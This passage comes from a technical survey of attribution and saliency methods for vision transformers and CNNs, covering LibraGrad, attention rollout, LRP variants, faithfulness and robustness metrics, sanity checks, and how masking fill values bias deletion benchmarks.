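Ali and colleagues fix the totals by treating some quantities as constants during the backward pass. The prediction itself does not change. Mehri and colleagues extend the idea in LibraGrad to more kinds of layer and combine it with many gradient methods. Writing $[\cdot]_{c}$ for "treat as constant", their main repairs are:

- Attention becomes $[\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top)]_{c}\,V$, so the gradient flows through the values only.
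- Layer normalisation becomes $(x-\mu)/[\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}]_{c}$, which is linear in *x*.
- GELU and similar activations become $x \odot [\mathrm{gate}(x)]_{c}$.
- Where a layer multiplies two branches of equal standing, each branch gets half the gradient. In the *x*·*x* example, this turns 18 back into 9.

Mehri and colleagues tested the repairs with a deletion test that scores how fast accuracy falls, so higher is better here. Across seven large transformers, the repairs raised the average score of Input×Gradient from 30.7 to 45.1. They raised the average for FullGrad+, a version of FullGrad that adds up maps from every layer, from 40.6 to 64.2. A random deletion order scored 25.4.

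On one of the seven, EVA2-S, they also tested FullGrad+ with different repairs switched off. It scored 71.7 with all repairs and 48.0 with none. Without the normalisation repair it fell to 49.9, and without the attention repair only to 65.2. Leaving out both gave 61.2, better than leaving out normalisation alone, so the two errors partly offset each other. The activation repair made almost no difference (71.6 without it). That is reassuring for older work, since *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations changed only the attention blocks.

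The results tables in Mehri and colleagues' paper contain exceptions to their claim that LibraGrad "universally enhances" gradient methods. On DeiT3, a multi-layer Grad-CAM matched the labelled objects less closely with LibraGrad than without it (46.7 against 60.3), and Input×Gradient got worse on a set of X-rays. The gains are still large and common enough to support the diagnosis. LibraGrad also helped on MLP-Mixer, which has layer normalisation but no attention, and this fits the finding that normalisation is the bigger problem. The tests did not include Swin or any other hierarchical transformer.

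### Following the attention weights

Other methods start from the attention weights, which only transformers have. In a ViT-B/16 layer, each head has a table of 197×197 weights, one for every pair of tokens. A single table covers only one layer, and by the later layers each token already contains information from other tokens.

Attention rollout multiplies the tables to estimate how much of each original token ends up in the class token. With $A_\ell$ for the average over the heads of layer ℓ,

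$$R_0 = I, \qquad R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}.$$

The identity matrix *I* stands for the skip connection, which carries each token forward unchanged. After the last layer, the class token's row of *R* contains one number per patch, and these 196 numbers form the map.

Rollout needs no gradients, but it relies on strong assumptions. The factor ½ weights attention and the skip connection equally in every layer. Rollout does not use the value vectors, so a patch with a large attention weight gets a high score even if its value vector is close to zero. It does not use the class scores either, so a photograph of a dog and a cat has the same rollout map for "dog" as for "cat".

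Rollout maps also tend to be diffuse, because each multiplication averages rows of the previous table. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, add that averaging the heads blurs patterns that only a few of them contain. They roll out each head separately and keep only the weights well above that head's mean. Some related methods multiply other per-layer scores, and Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, found that one of these gave almost all-zero maps on a ViT, because multiplying many small numbers gives a result near zero. They got better results by applying an attribution method separately at each layer in the second half of the network and adding up the maps, which also avoids the noisy early layers.

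*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) makes rollout specific to a class. The method starts with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique that passes the class score backwards through the network. At each layer, LRP divides each value's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same, a property called conservation.

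Proportional division preserves the total relevance at skip connections, which add two branches together, but it can assign very large values to the individual branches. If the branches are 101 and −100, their sum is 1, so an incoming relevance of 1 splits into 101 and −100. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale both branches so that each one's total relevance stays between zero and the incoming amount.

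The backward pass gives a relevance $R^A$ and a gradient ∇*A* for every attention weight. They multiply the two, set negative products to zero, average over heads and put the result into a rollout-style recursion:

$$R_\ell = (I + E_\ell)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad E_\ell = \mathrm{mean}_h\big(\nabla A_\ell \odot R^{A}_\ell\big)^{+}.$$

The map again comes from the class token's row. The gradient makes it class-specific, so "dog" and "cat" get different maps. Their 2021 method, which later papers call GenAtt or GAE, is simpler to program. It drops the relevance step and uses the attention weights themselves: $E_\ell = \mathrm{mean}_h(\nabla A_\ell \odot A_\ell)^{+}$. In both versions the map shows only evidence for the class, because the recursion discards negative products at every layer.

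### Relevance through the whole block

AttnLRP keeps the backward propagation and does without rollout. Achtibat and colleagues give every operation in the transformer its own rule for dividing relevance. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$, weights $W_{ji}$ and outputs $z_j$, the standard rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j.$$

Activations and the rescaling step in layer normalisation pass relevance through unchanged. When attention multiplies its weights by the values, each side receives half. The softmax step needs a rule of its own. With inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, it is

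$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big).$$

This rule lets some relevance disappear. When all its inputs are zero, softmax still gives every token the same positive weight, so part of its output does not come from the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues treat that part as a hidden bias term. They give an example in which earlier variants, which forced all the relevance back onto the inputs, produced scores that reached about 10¹⁵.

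AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys, so it can assign relevance to a patch for changing where attention goes. CP-LRP, the method of Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights as constants, so no relevance reaches the queries and keys. Like LibraGrad, it assigns relevance only through the values that attention carries.

On ViTs, the more important choice is how to suppress noise. Suppose two inputs contribute +10 and −9 to an output of 1. The standard rule multiplies the incoming relevance by 10 and −9. The γ-rule gives positive contributions extra weight when the output is positive, and with γ = 1 the factors shrink to 1.82 and −0.82. On ViT-B/16, this change alone raised CP-LRP's faithfulness score from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP, which also sends relevance through the softmax, scored only slightly higher with the same rule, at 6.19. Most of the gain therefore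 came from damping large opposing contributions. However, γ needs tuning for each network and dataset.

A ViT also adds position embeddings to the patch tokens, so part of the relevance that reaches the input belongs to a patch's position and not to its pixels. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that existing LRP methods for transformers leave this part out, which violates conservation.

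### Which networks each method can run on

Rollout and both of Chefer's methods need a square table of token-to-token weights in every layer, the same tokens in every layer, and a class token whose row gives the map. Of the eight backbones that Nishankar and colleagues use, only ViT-B/16 has all three. ResNet-50 has no attention. The five later transformer designs have no class token, and their tokens change as the grid shrinks. None of them has such a table in every layer either. Swin and MaxViT split attention into smaller groups of tokens, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT form no pairwise weights, and PVT-v2 has fewer keys than queries in most layers, so one cannot add the identity matrix to its table.

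One could work around Swin's window tables by placing them inside a larger table and averaging its rows at the end, but that would be a new method, and results on ViT-B/16 would not show how well it works.

AttnLRP does not need a class token. Mehri and colleagues ran it on SigLIP, a ViT without one, in their LibraGrad tests, but had to leave out rollout for that model. Nishankar and colleagues nevertheless report AttnLRP only for ViT-B/16, because the AttnLRP software has no dedicated rules for the other kinds of attention and would fall back on generic ones. For Swin, the problem seems to be mainly missing software, since each window still uses ordinary softmax attention. EfficientViT has no softmax, so it would need different rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) takes a more general approach with DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to the basic operations that the software records during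 a forward pass. It is "model-agnostic" only in a loose sense, since it still has to trace every operation inside the network.

The table lists what each method requires in its published form. "Softmax attention" means the method needs softmax attention weights, not merely that it can run on a network that has them.

| Method | Differentiable network | Spatial feature grid | Class token | Softmax attention | Where it runs |
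|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP | No | No | No | No | Any classifier |
| Plain gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Expected Gradients | Yes | No | No | No | All eight backbones |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | Yes; on a ViT, patch tokens from before the last attention step | No | No | All eight backbones |
| LibraGrad repairs | Yes | No | No | No | Networks whose layer types have a repair; tested on plain ViTs and MLP-Mixer |
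| Attention rollout | No | No | Yes | Yes, all tokens in one table | ViT-B/16 only |
| Chefer's two methods | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, all tokens in one table | ViT-B/16 only |
| AttnLRP | Yes | No | No | Yes | ViT-B/16 only, with the published rules |

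## How an attribution map is judged

A method can run on a network and still produce a poor attribution map. Most of the five criteria introduced earlier (faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity and compute) have several competing metrics. Klein and colleagues use eleven for faithfulness alone, and find that metrics for the same criterion often disagree.

### Faithfulness

Most faithfulness metrics hide parts of the picture and record the class score, much as the black-box methods do.

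The deletion score, which appeared earlier in the comparison of RISE and LIME, is the area under a curve. With $f_k$ for the class score after hiding the top *k* of *n* regions,

$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f_{k-1}+f_k}{2}.$$

A lower area is better. On the zebra picture, a map that ranks the patches 1, 2, 3, 4 produces the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and an area of 0.40. The order 3, 4, 1, 2 hides the grass first, so the score stays at 0.9 until the last patch is hidden, and the area is 0.80. These are the best and worst results possible on this picture. For insertion, $f_k$ is the class score after revealing the top *k* regions, and a higher area is better. The first order has an insertion area of 0.80 and the second has 0.40.

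The two tests agree on those maps, but they measure different things. A map scores well on insertion if its top regions are enough to produce the class, and well on deletion if the network can't predict the class without them. The order 1, 3, 4, 2 gets the best possible insertion score (0.80) but the worst possible deletion score (0.80), because patch 2 is removed last and sustains the prediction until then. The order 3, 1, 2, 4 gets 0.60 on both, which is worse on insertion but better on deletion.

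Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals are possible between any two of three established faithfulness metrics. In their view, the word "faithful" leaves open several choices that have to be made based on the intended use. That seems right, since someone who wants to know whether a ship classifier would still work without the water needs something like deletion, while insertion is the better test of whether water alone would produce the answer "ship".

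Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. Faithfulness correlation also uses their size. As Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it, one hides random sets *S* of *m* regions and correlates each set's total score with the drop that hiding it causes:

$$\mathrm{FC} = \underset{S:\,|S|=m}{\mathrm{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i\in S} a_i,\; f(N) - f(N\setminus S)\Big).$$

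The result depends heavily on *m*. For the map that gives each striped patch 0.4 and the grass 0, the correlation is 1 if we hide three patches at a time and 0.77 if we hide two. If we hide only one, the class score never drops, so there is no correlation to compute. Nishankar and colleagues hide 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the picture, and in their benchmark the metric could not distinguish between the methods.

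Faithfulness estimate, which goes back to *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), replaces the random sets with an ordered list. One sorts the pixels from highest to lowest score, cuts the list into equal groups $G_1, G_2, \dots$ and hides one group at a time:

$$\mathrm{FE} = \underset{j}{\mathrm{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i\in G_j} a_i,\; f(N) - f(N\setminus G_j)\Big).$$

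With groups of two patches, the zebra map above scores 1, and a map that marks the grass scores −1. With groups of one patch, the estimate fails for the same reason as before.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the squared error instead of a correlation. If *I* is the change subtracted from picture *x*, the infidelity of a map *a* is

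$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top} a - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big],$$

and lower is better. They also prove that the choice of *I* decides which method wins. If *I* removes one pixel at a time, the best possible map is the one that single-pixel occlusion draws. If it removes random sets with KernelSHAP's weights, the best map consists of Shapley values. (Both results hold once the map is multiplied by the pixel values.) If *I* is a vanishingly small change to one pixel, the best map is the gradient. On the zebra picture, hiding one patch at a time gives occlusion's blank map a perfect infidelity of 0 and the Shapley map 0.08. A benchmark that removes pixels in the way one of its methods does will tend to favour that method.

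All these metrics follow the score of a single class. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) objects that people often want to know why the network chose one class over another, such as "sports car" over "convertible". If hiding the wheels lowers both scores, deletion rewards a map for marking them, even though they don't help to tell the two classes apart. The paper proposes tracking the gap between the two scores as the marked regions are hidden.

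### Robustness

Max-Sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues also introduced, measures robustness by the largest change in the map within a distance *r* of the picture:

$$\mathrm{SENS_{MAX}} = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|a(y)-a(x)\|.$$

A lower value is better. Nobody can check every picture within that distance, so users sample a few and take the largest change they see, which can only underestimate the true maximum. Nishankar and colleagues use three samples. Doubling every score in a map also doubles the value, so comparisons are fair only between maps on a common scale.

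A high value can come from the network rather than the method. If a slight change to the picture makes the network use different evidence, a faithful map should change too. Bhatt and colleagues partly address this by counting only neighbouring pictures that get the same output.

Yeh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, averaging a map over nearby pictures can make it both more stable and more faithful. On MNIST's handwritten digits, SmoothGrad cut the gradient map's Max-Sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, smoothing Input×Gradient roughly halved its Max-Sensitivity (1.16 to 0.59) but hardly changed its infidelity (0.25 to 0.24). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the real tension is between being faithful at one exact picture and being faithful on average over a neighbourhood.

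### Localisation

The Pointing Game looks only at the highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if it lies inside the object's labelled box:

$$\mathrm{PG} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}.$$

Large boxes are easy to hit. In the 1,000 pictures that Nishankar and colleagues use, the average box covers 59% of the picture, so even a randomly chosen pixel usually falls inside the box.

The energy-based Pointing Game uses the whole map. For non-negative scores and an object region *B*, it is the share of the total that falls inside:

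$$\mathrm{EBPG} = \frac{\sum_{i\in B} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

*B* can be a box or the object's exact outline. Nishankar and colleagues use the outline, which encloses 18% of the image on average, so a map with the same value everywhere would score about 0.18.

Rescaling the map can change this version's score. RISE's raw map of the zebra picture (0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7) has 56% of its energy on the stripes, but when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it has all of its energy there. The map scores a hit in the Pointing Game either way.

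### Complexity and cost

Sparseness measures how concentrated a map is. It is the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. With *n* non-negative scores sorted from lowest to highest,

$$\mathrm{SP} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,a_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i}.$$

On four patches, a constant map has a sparseness of 0, a map with equal non-zero scores on two patches and zero on the others has 0.50, and a map with a single non-zero patch has 0.75. Bhatt and colleagues instead use entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is region $i$'s share of the total absolute score. Simpler maps have higher sparseness but lower entropy, so the same three maps get 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

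Nishankar and colleagues warn that sparseness depends on a map's resolution as well as on how concentrated its scores are. Suppose the object fills a tenth of the picture and every pixel on it scores 1, while the background pixels score +0.2 or −0.2 at random. Taking absolute values turns the whole background into 0.2, and sparseness is 0.26. A coarse method gives one score to each large cell. If that score is the average of the cell's pixels, the positive and negative noise largely cancels before the absolute-value step. The background then falls to about 0 and sparseness rises to about 0.90, even though both maps carry the same evidence about the object. Low resolution can also reduce sparseness, for instance by spreading a thin line over a whole cell, so comparing the sparseness of a 7×7 map with that of a pixel-level one can mislead in either direction.

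Cost is usually the average time per map. A rough estimate is

$$T \approx n_f t_f + n_b t_b,$$

where $n_f$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of forward and backward passes and $t_f$ and $t_b$ the time each takes. Measured times also depend on the hardware and on how many masked pictures it processes at once, so times from different studies are hard to compare.

### Scrambling the weights

A method could do fairly well on some of these metrics by tracing the outlines in a picture, because networks often use the information there. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check for this, called parameter randomisation, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, draws the map again and measures how similar the two maps are. If they are nearly the same, the map cannot depend much on what the network learned. The cascading version randomises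 the layers one after another, starting from the output, and keeps each layer randomised as it moves to the next. The other version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the rest.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

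Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient can pass or fail a test that scrambles a network's weights, depending on how the maps are compared. When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of the CNN Inception v3, a bird was still recognisable in both maps, because multiplying by the input copies the picture into the map. The signs of the scores, however, changed almost at once. Yeh and colleagues scrambled only the last layer of a ResNet-50 and found a rank correlation of 0.18 between the old and new Integrated Gradients maps, or 0.61 when they took absolute values first. Benchmarks that take absolute values, as Nishankar and colleagues do, therefore discard the signs, which are the part of these maps that reacts most to the weights.

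The choice of similarity measure affects the result on transformers too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the cascading check to HiT, a vision transformer, and found more similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation. The task also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed on them.

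Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, go further and argue that the check should not be used to rank methods at all. A map of fresh random noise passes easily because two noise maps have nothing in common, and noisy gradient maps benefit from the same effect. But a faithful map should keep some of its structure. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the image, the upper layers can't use it, whatever their weights are, so that part of the map should stay blank. Skip connections also help preserve structure by carrying signals around a randomized layer. In a ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues found that the class scores before and after randomizing a layer were clearly correlated. ViTs have skip connections around every attention step, so the same caution should apply to them.

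They also found that Guided Backpropagation, despite failing the check, clearly beat the plain gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients on an occlusion test of faithfulness. The check is useful for catching a method that ignores the weights, but how much a map changes is otherwise poor evidence of its quality.

*Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers* (Stassin, Corduant and colleagues, 2023) describes a related check that keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the class being explained. If the map for "dog" closely matches the map for "boat", the method is not explaining the class. Attention rollout fails this check because it ignores the class scores and so produces the same map for every class.

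### When the criteria conflict

Four simple maps of the zebra picture are enough to show that the criteria can conflict. The object's box surrounds the two striped patches. The deletion and insertion scores are averages, with ties broken at random.

| Scores on patches 1, 2, 3, 4 | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Energy inside the box | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
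| 1, 1, 0, 0 (both striped patches) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (one striped patch) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (constant) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (grass) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

The one-patch map is the sparsest and matches the two-patch map on insertion and localisation, but it does worse on deletion because it leaves out half the evidence. A method that returns the constant map for every picture has a Max-Sensitivity of 0. As Yeh and colleagues point out, no method can be more stable, yet the map contains no information about the picture or the network.

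Now suppose a different network recognises zebras by the grass, with a score of 0.9 if at least one grass patch is visible and 0.1 otherwise. The stripe map's localisation and sparseness scores stay the same, because neither calculation involves the network. Its deletion score becomes 0.80 and its insertion score 0.40, the worst possible on both. The grass map is now the faithful one, but its localisation score is 0. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the same problem using the example of a car on a road, and Stassin and colleagues leave localisation out of their comparison partly for this reason.

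Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one network to rely on the animal and another to rely on the caption. The caption network was 98% accurate from the caption alone and no better than guessing from the animal alone, so a box around the animal would have rewarded the wrong map. Sixteen people looked at maps and judged which half each network used. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, 53% with Integrated Gradients and 88% with a map built to minimise infidelity. That last map had an advantage, because Yeh and colleagues had optimised it to match the effect of hiding one half or the other, which was what people had to judge.

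## What removing part of an image does to each network

Deletion, insertion and most other faithfulness metrics assume that hiding a region removes its evidence and does nothing else. But a photograph with black squares on it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the ImageNet images the network learned from, and the squares themselves can affect the network's output. The class score may therefore fall even if the squares covered nothing important.

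Suppose a second network classifies the zebra picture as a crossword once any two of its four patches are black, and gives "zebra" a score of 0.1 whatever is still visible. Hiding the stripes first produces the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, and so does hiding the grass first. Every order now has a deletion area of 0.40, the best possible result on the original network, so the test can no longer distinguish a good map from a bad one. Worse, anyone comparing the two networks by their deletion scores would conclude that attribution works better on the second.

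### Black patches on a ResNet and a ViT

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found something close to this on real CNNs. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S (26 and 22 million parameters) and ResNet-18 with ViT-T (12 and 5 million). All four learned from ImageNet with the same basic augmentation, random crops and flips. Jain and colleagues removed 16×16 patches step by step from 10,000 validation images and tracked three quantities:

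- Class entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of images that the network assigns to class *c*. It is about 6.9 if all 1,000 classes come up equally often, and it falls as predictions pile up in a few classes.
- The share of images that keep their original prediction.
- How close in meaning a changed prediction is to the original one, according to WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

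When half of each image was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions often changed even when the least salient patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. ViT-S mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class. In their example, the ViT's prediction changed from flatworm to sea slug, while the ResNet's changed from flatworm to jigsaw puzzle.

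In this comparison, Jain and colleagues removed patches from the ViT's input by dropping tokens instead of blacking out pixels. They cut the image into patches, added the position embeddings, deleted the tokens of the hidden patches and passed on the rest. With half the image removed, 98 patch tokens and the class token go through the layers, and each patch token keeps its original position embedding. Attention accepts any number of tokens, so the ViT needs no fill value, whereas a CNN needs one because its filters require a complete grid.

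The main comparison therefore changes both the network and the removal method. An appendix separates their effects by blacking out pixels for ViT-S too. ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50 on all three measures, and dropping tokens instead reduced its bias further.

For the ResNet, replacing black with the average ImageNet colour, a random colour or random pixels made little difference. Blur reduced the bias, but it removed less evidence because the object was still recognisable. The choice of replacement can also matter for a transformer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that, on maps of silicon wafers, a ViT-Tiny's deletion score rose from 0.221 with zeros to 0.693 with blur.

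Removing part of an image can leave a ViT far more accurate than a convolutional network. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that with half the image removed, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of images correctly, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a ViT of similar size, classified 70% correctly.

### Architecture or training?

Training accounts for a good part of these differences, alongside convolution and attention. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared two versions of ResNet-50, one trained with the standard procedure and the other with a newer procedure that uses elaborate augmentation. When they covered regions with the average ImageNet colour, the standard version quickly stopped predicting the original class, while the newer one still predicted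 it confidently on heavily covered pictures. Two benchmarks that both list "ResNet-50" could therefore report different deletion scores merely because they used different weights.

The difference between the 0.1% and 70% above shouldn't be attributed to architecture alone, because DeiT's training includes much heavier augmentation. But training probably doesn't explain all of the difference either, since the networks of Jain and colleagues shared their augmentation, though not the rest of their training, and still behaved differently.

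How patches are removed also matters, and CNNs have better options than black squares. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) proposes layer masking, which comes close to token dropping for a CNN. At every layer, it carries the mask along with the features, fills a thin border inside the masked area with the average of the neighbouring visible cells, and then applies the filters. The border prevents the filters from reacting to a sharp edge that wasn't in the original image. At the end, the network averages only the cells that visible pixels reached. With half of the 16×16 patches removed, ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy, though DeiT was more robust.

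Balasubramanian and Feizi also removed regions in different orders and computed the area under the accuracy curve. They created the superpixels with Quickshift, an algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels. If a test works, removing the most salient regions first should give a lower area than removing regions at random.

| Removal on ResNet-50 | 16×16 patches, random order | 16×16 patches, most salient first | Superpixels, random order | Superpixels, most salient first |
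|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.395 | 0.124 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.463 | 0.137 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.551 | 0.159 |

With black or grey 16×16 patches, removing patches in random order harms a CNN's predictions far more than removing the most salient ones first. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares look like a maze or crossword, whereas salient patches tend to lie together and form one large hole. With layer masking, or with superpixels even when they are filled with black, removing the salient regions first does more harm, as it should. A deletion test on a CNN can therefore fail completely with one shape of region and work tolerably with another. The shape can also cause errors of its own, because the network can still detect sunglasses from a hole that follows their outline.

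ViTs can also have missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a ViT-B/16 that detects a tumour in a brain scan but switches its prediction to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible. They found the bias in ViTs on medical images, where there are only a few classes and the wrong predictions can easily fall into one of them.

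### What the masks do to LIME

The black-box methods hide regions to draw their maps, so missingness bias can affect the map as well as the test. Jain and colleagues drew LIME maps with eight fill colours and measured how closely the highest-scored patches agreed for each of the 28 pairs of colours. On ResNet-50, the maps agreed little more than random maps would. On the ViT with dropped tokens, they agreed perfectly, but only because the calculation uses no fill colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they are correct.

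In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues removed the highest-scoring patches and counted how many images kept their prediction. For each network, they chose patches using its own LIME map, the map of a twin trained from a different random seed, the other architecture's map, and a random map. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own map changed the most predictions and its twin's came second, while the ResNet's map and the random one had little effect.

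The ResNet result could mean that LIME's maps are bad, or that black patches flip predictions wherever they fall, which would hide the difference between good and bad maps. Balasubramanian and Feizi drew LIME maps of ResNet-50 using black fill, grey fill and layer masking, then tested all of them by greying out the top 20 patches. Accuracy fell to 0.70 for maps drawn with black fill, 0.61 with grey and 0.33 with layer masking, where lower accuracy indicates a better map. Because the test was identical, the difference must come from the maps, so black patches damage LIME's maps of a CNN and not just their evaluation.

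Jain and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out in its training images. It then changed its predictions much less often when patches disappeared, and its own LIME map clearly beat the other three. Retraining ViT-S with dropped tokens changed little. The repair has an obvious cost, though: the retrained ResNet is a different network, and a map of how it classifies a picture may not apply to the original. (A milder version of the idea trains the network on images with one deleted patch.)

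Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's outputs without changing the network. They pass the vector of class scores *z* through a linear layer, $Wz + b$, fitted so that the prediction on a masked picture matches the prediction on the full one. On their medical tasks, this often reduced the bias more than retraining the network or masking its attention. Fitting *W* should be harder with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where it has a million entries. They warn of overfitting when there are many classes and suggest fitting only the diagonal.

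### The fill value can choose the winner

Blücher and colleagues removed random regions of images, without using an attribution map, and measured how the average class score changed. Changing what filled the regions moved this score by 0.188 (interquartile range), while changing the network moved it by 0.055. They tested only three networks, two of them ResNet-50s, so the network's effect could easily be larger with other networks. The fill's effect is large enough that it could also change how explanation methods rank.

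Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested this directly. They ran more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 and computed the deletion scores with four groups of fill values:

- noise, either uniform or Gaussian;
- a single value, such as zero or the mean or median colour of the dataset;
- material from the image itself, such as its average colour or its own pixels in shuffled order;
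- versions of the image with part of its frequency content scrambled.

The deletion ranking changed so much with the fill value that one could favour a method by choosing that value. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but Picard and colleagues argue that this doesn't count in insertion's favour. At each step they measured how far the picture was from the nearest training image in the network's feature space. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far outside the training distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary ones. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, so its steady ranking may mostly reflect which methods bring the picture closer to the training images fastest.

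In a repeat of the experiment on a ViT with 16×16 patches, using nine fill values and 6,000 maps, deletion was as unreliable as on the ResNet and insertion was less stable. A ViT may handle partly covered images better, but how explanation methods rank on it still depends on the fill value.

The problem arises even in a linear classifier $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Replacing pixel *i* with zero lowers the score by $w_i x_i$, so the best deletion order sorts the pixels by $w_i x_i$. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients from a zero image, occlusion and RISE all produce that order on this classifier. If we instead subtract random noise between 0 and 1 from the pixel, the score drops by $w_i/2$ on average, and the best order sorts the pixels by $w_i$ alone, as the signed gradient and SmoothGrad do.

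For example, suppose pixel A has value 0.9 and weight 1, and pixel B has value 0.2 and weight 2. Replacing A with zero lowers the score by 0.9 and replacing B with zero lowers it by 0.4, so A should be hidden first. Subtracting noise instead lowers the score on average by 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, so B should be hidden first. Picard and colleagues state their result for added noise, but adding noise raises the average score by $w_i/2$, so the order should be reversed. This looks like a sign error, but their main point still holds that which method is best depends on the fill value, even when we know exactly how a classifier works.

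Their remedy is to build a separate fill image for each network. They search for an image that makes the last layer's input vector, *h*, zero, so that the class scores equal that layer's constants. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and adjust only the phases.

Picard and colleagues found that this image removes more information than the usual fill values while staying closer to the training distribution. I would put limited weight on that comparison, because they measure both properties from the network's outputs and features, and the image was optimised over those same features. An image that is empty as a whole may also look odd when it covers half of a zebra. The images for nine networks also differed greatly, so no single fill is empty for both a ResNet and a ViT, which makes it harder to compare architectures.

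Realistic fills have their own problem, because they can put back the evidence that was removed. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, a generative model used to fill in the snow will produce more snow.

Blücher and colleagues try to cancel the effect of the fill instead. They remove the least important regions first, then repeat the test with the most important regions first, and subtract the area under the second curve from the area under the first. If the unnatural look of the filled images lowers both curves equally, the subtraction cancels it. They report consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing regions. Picard and colleagues tried the same measure on twelve methods with ten fill values and found that the ranking still changed with the fill, perhaps because their fills removed more information. Subtraction also can't recover a signal that the mask has destroyed, as with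 the zebra network that is prone to predicting "crossword", where the difference is zero for every map.

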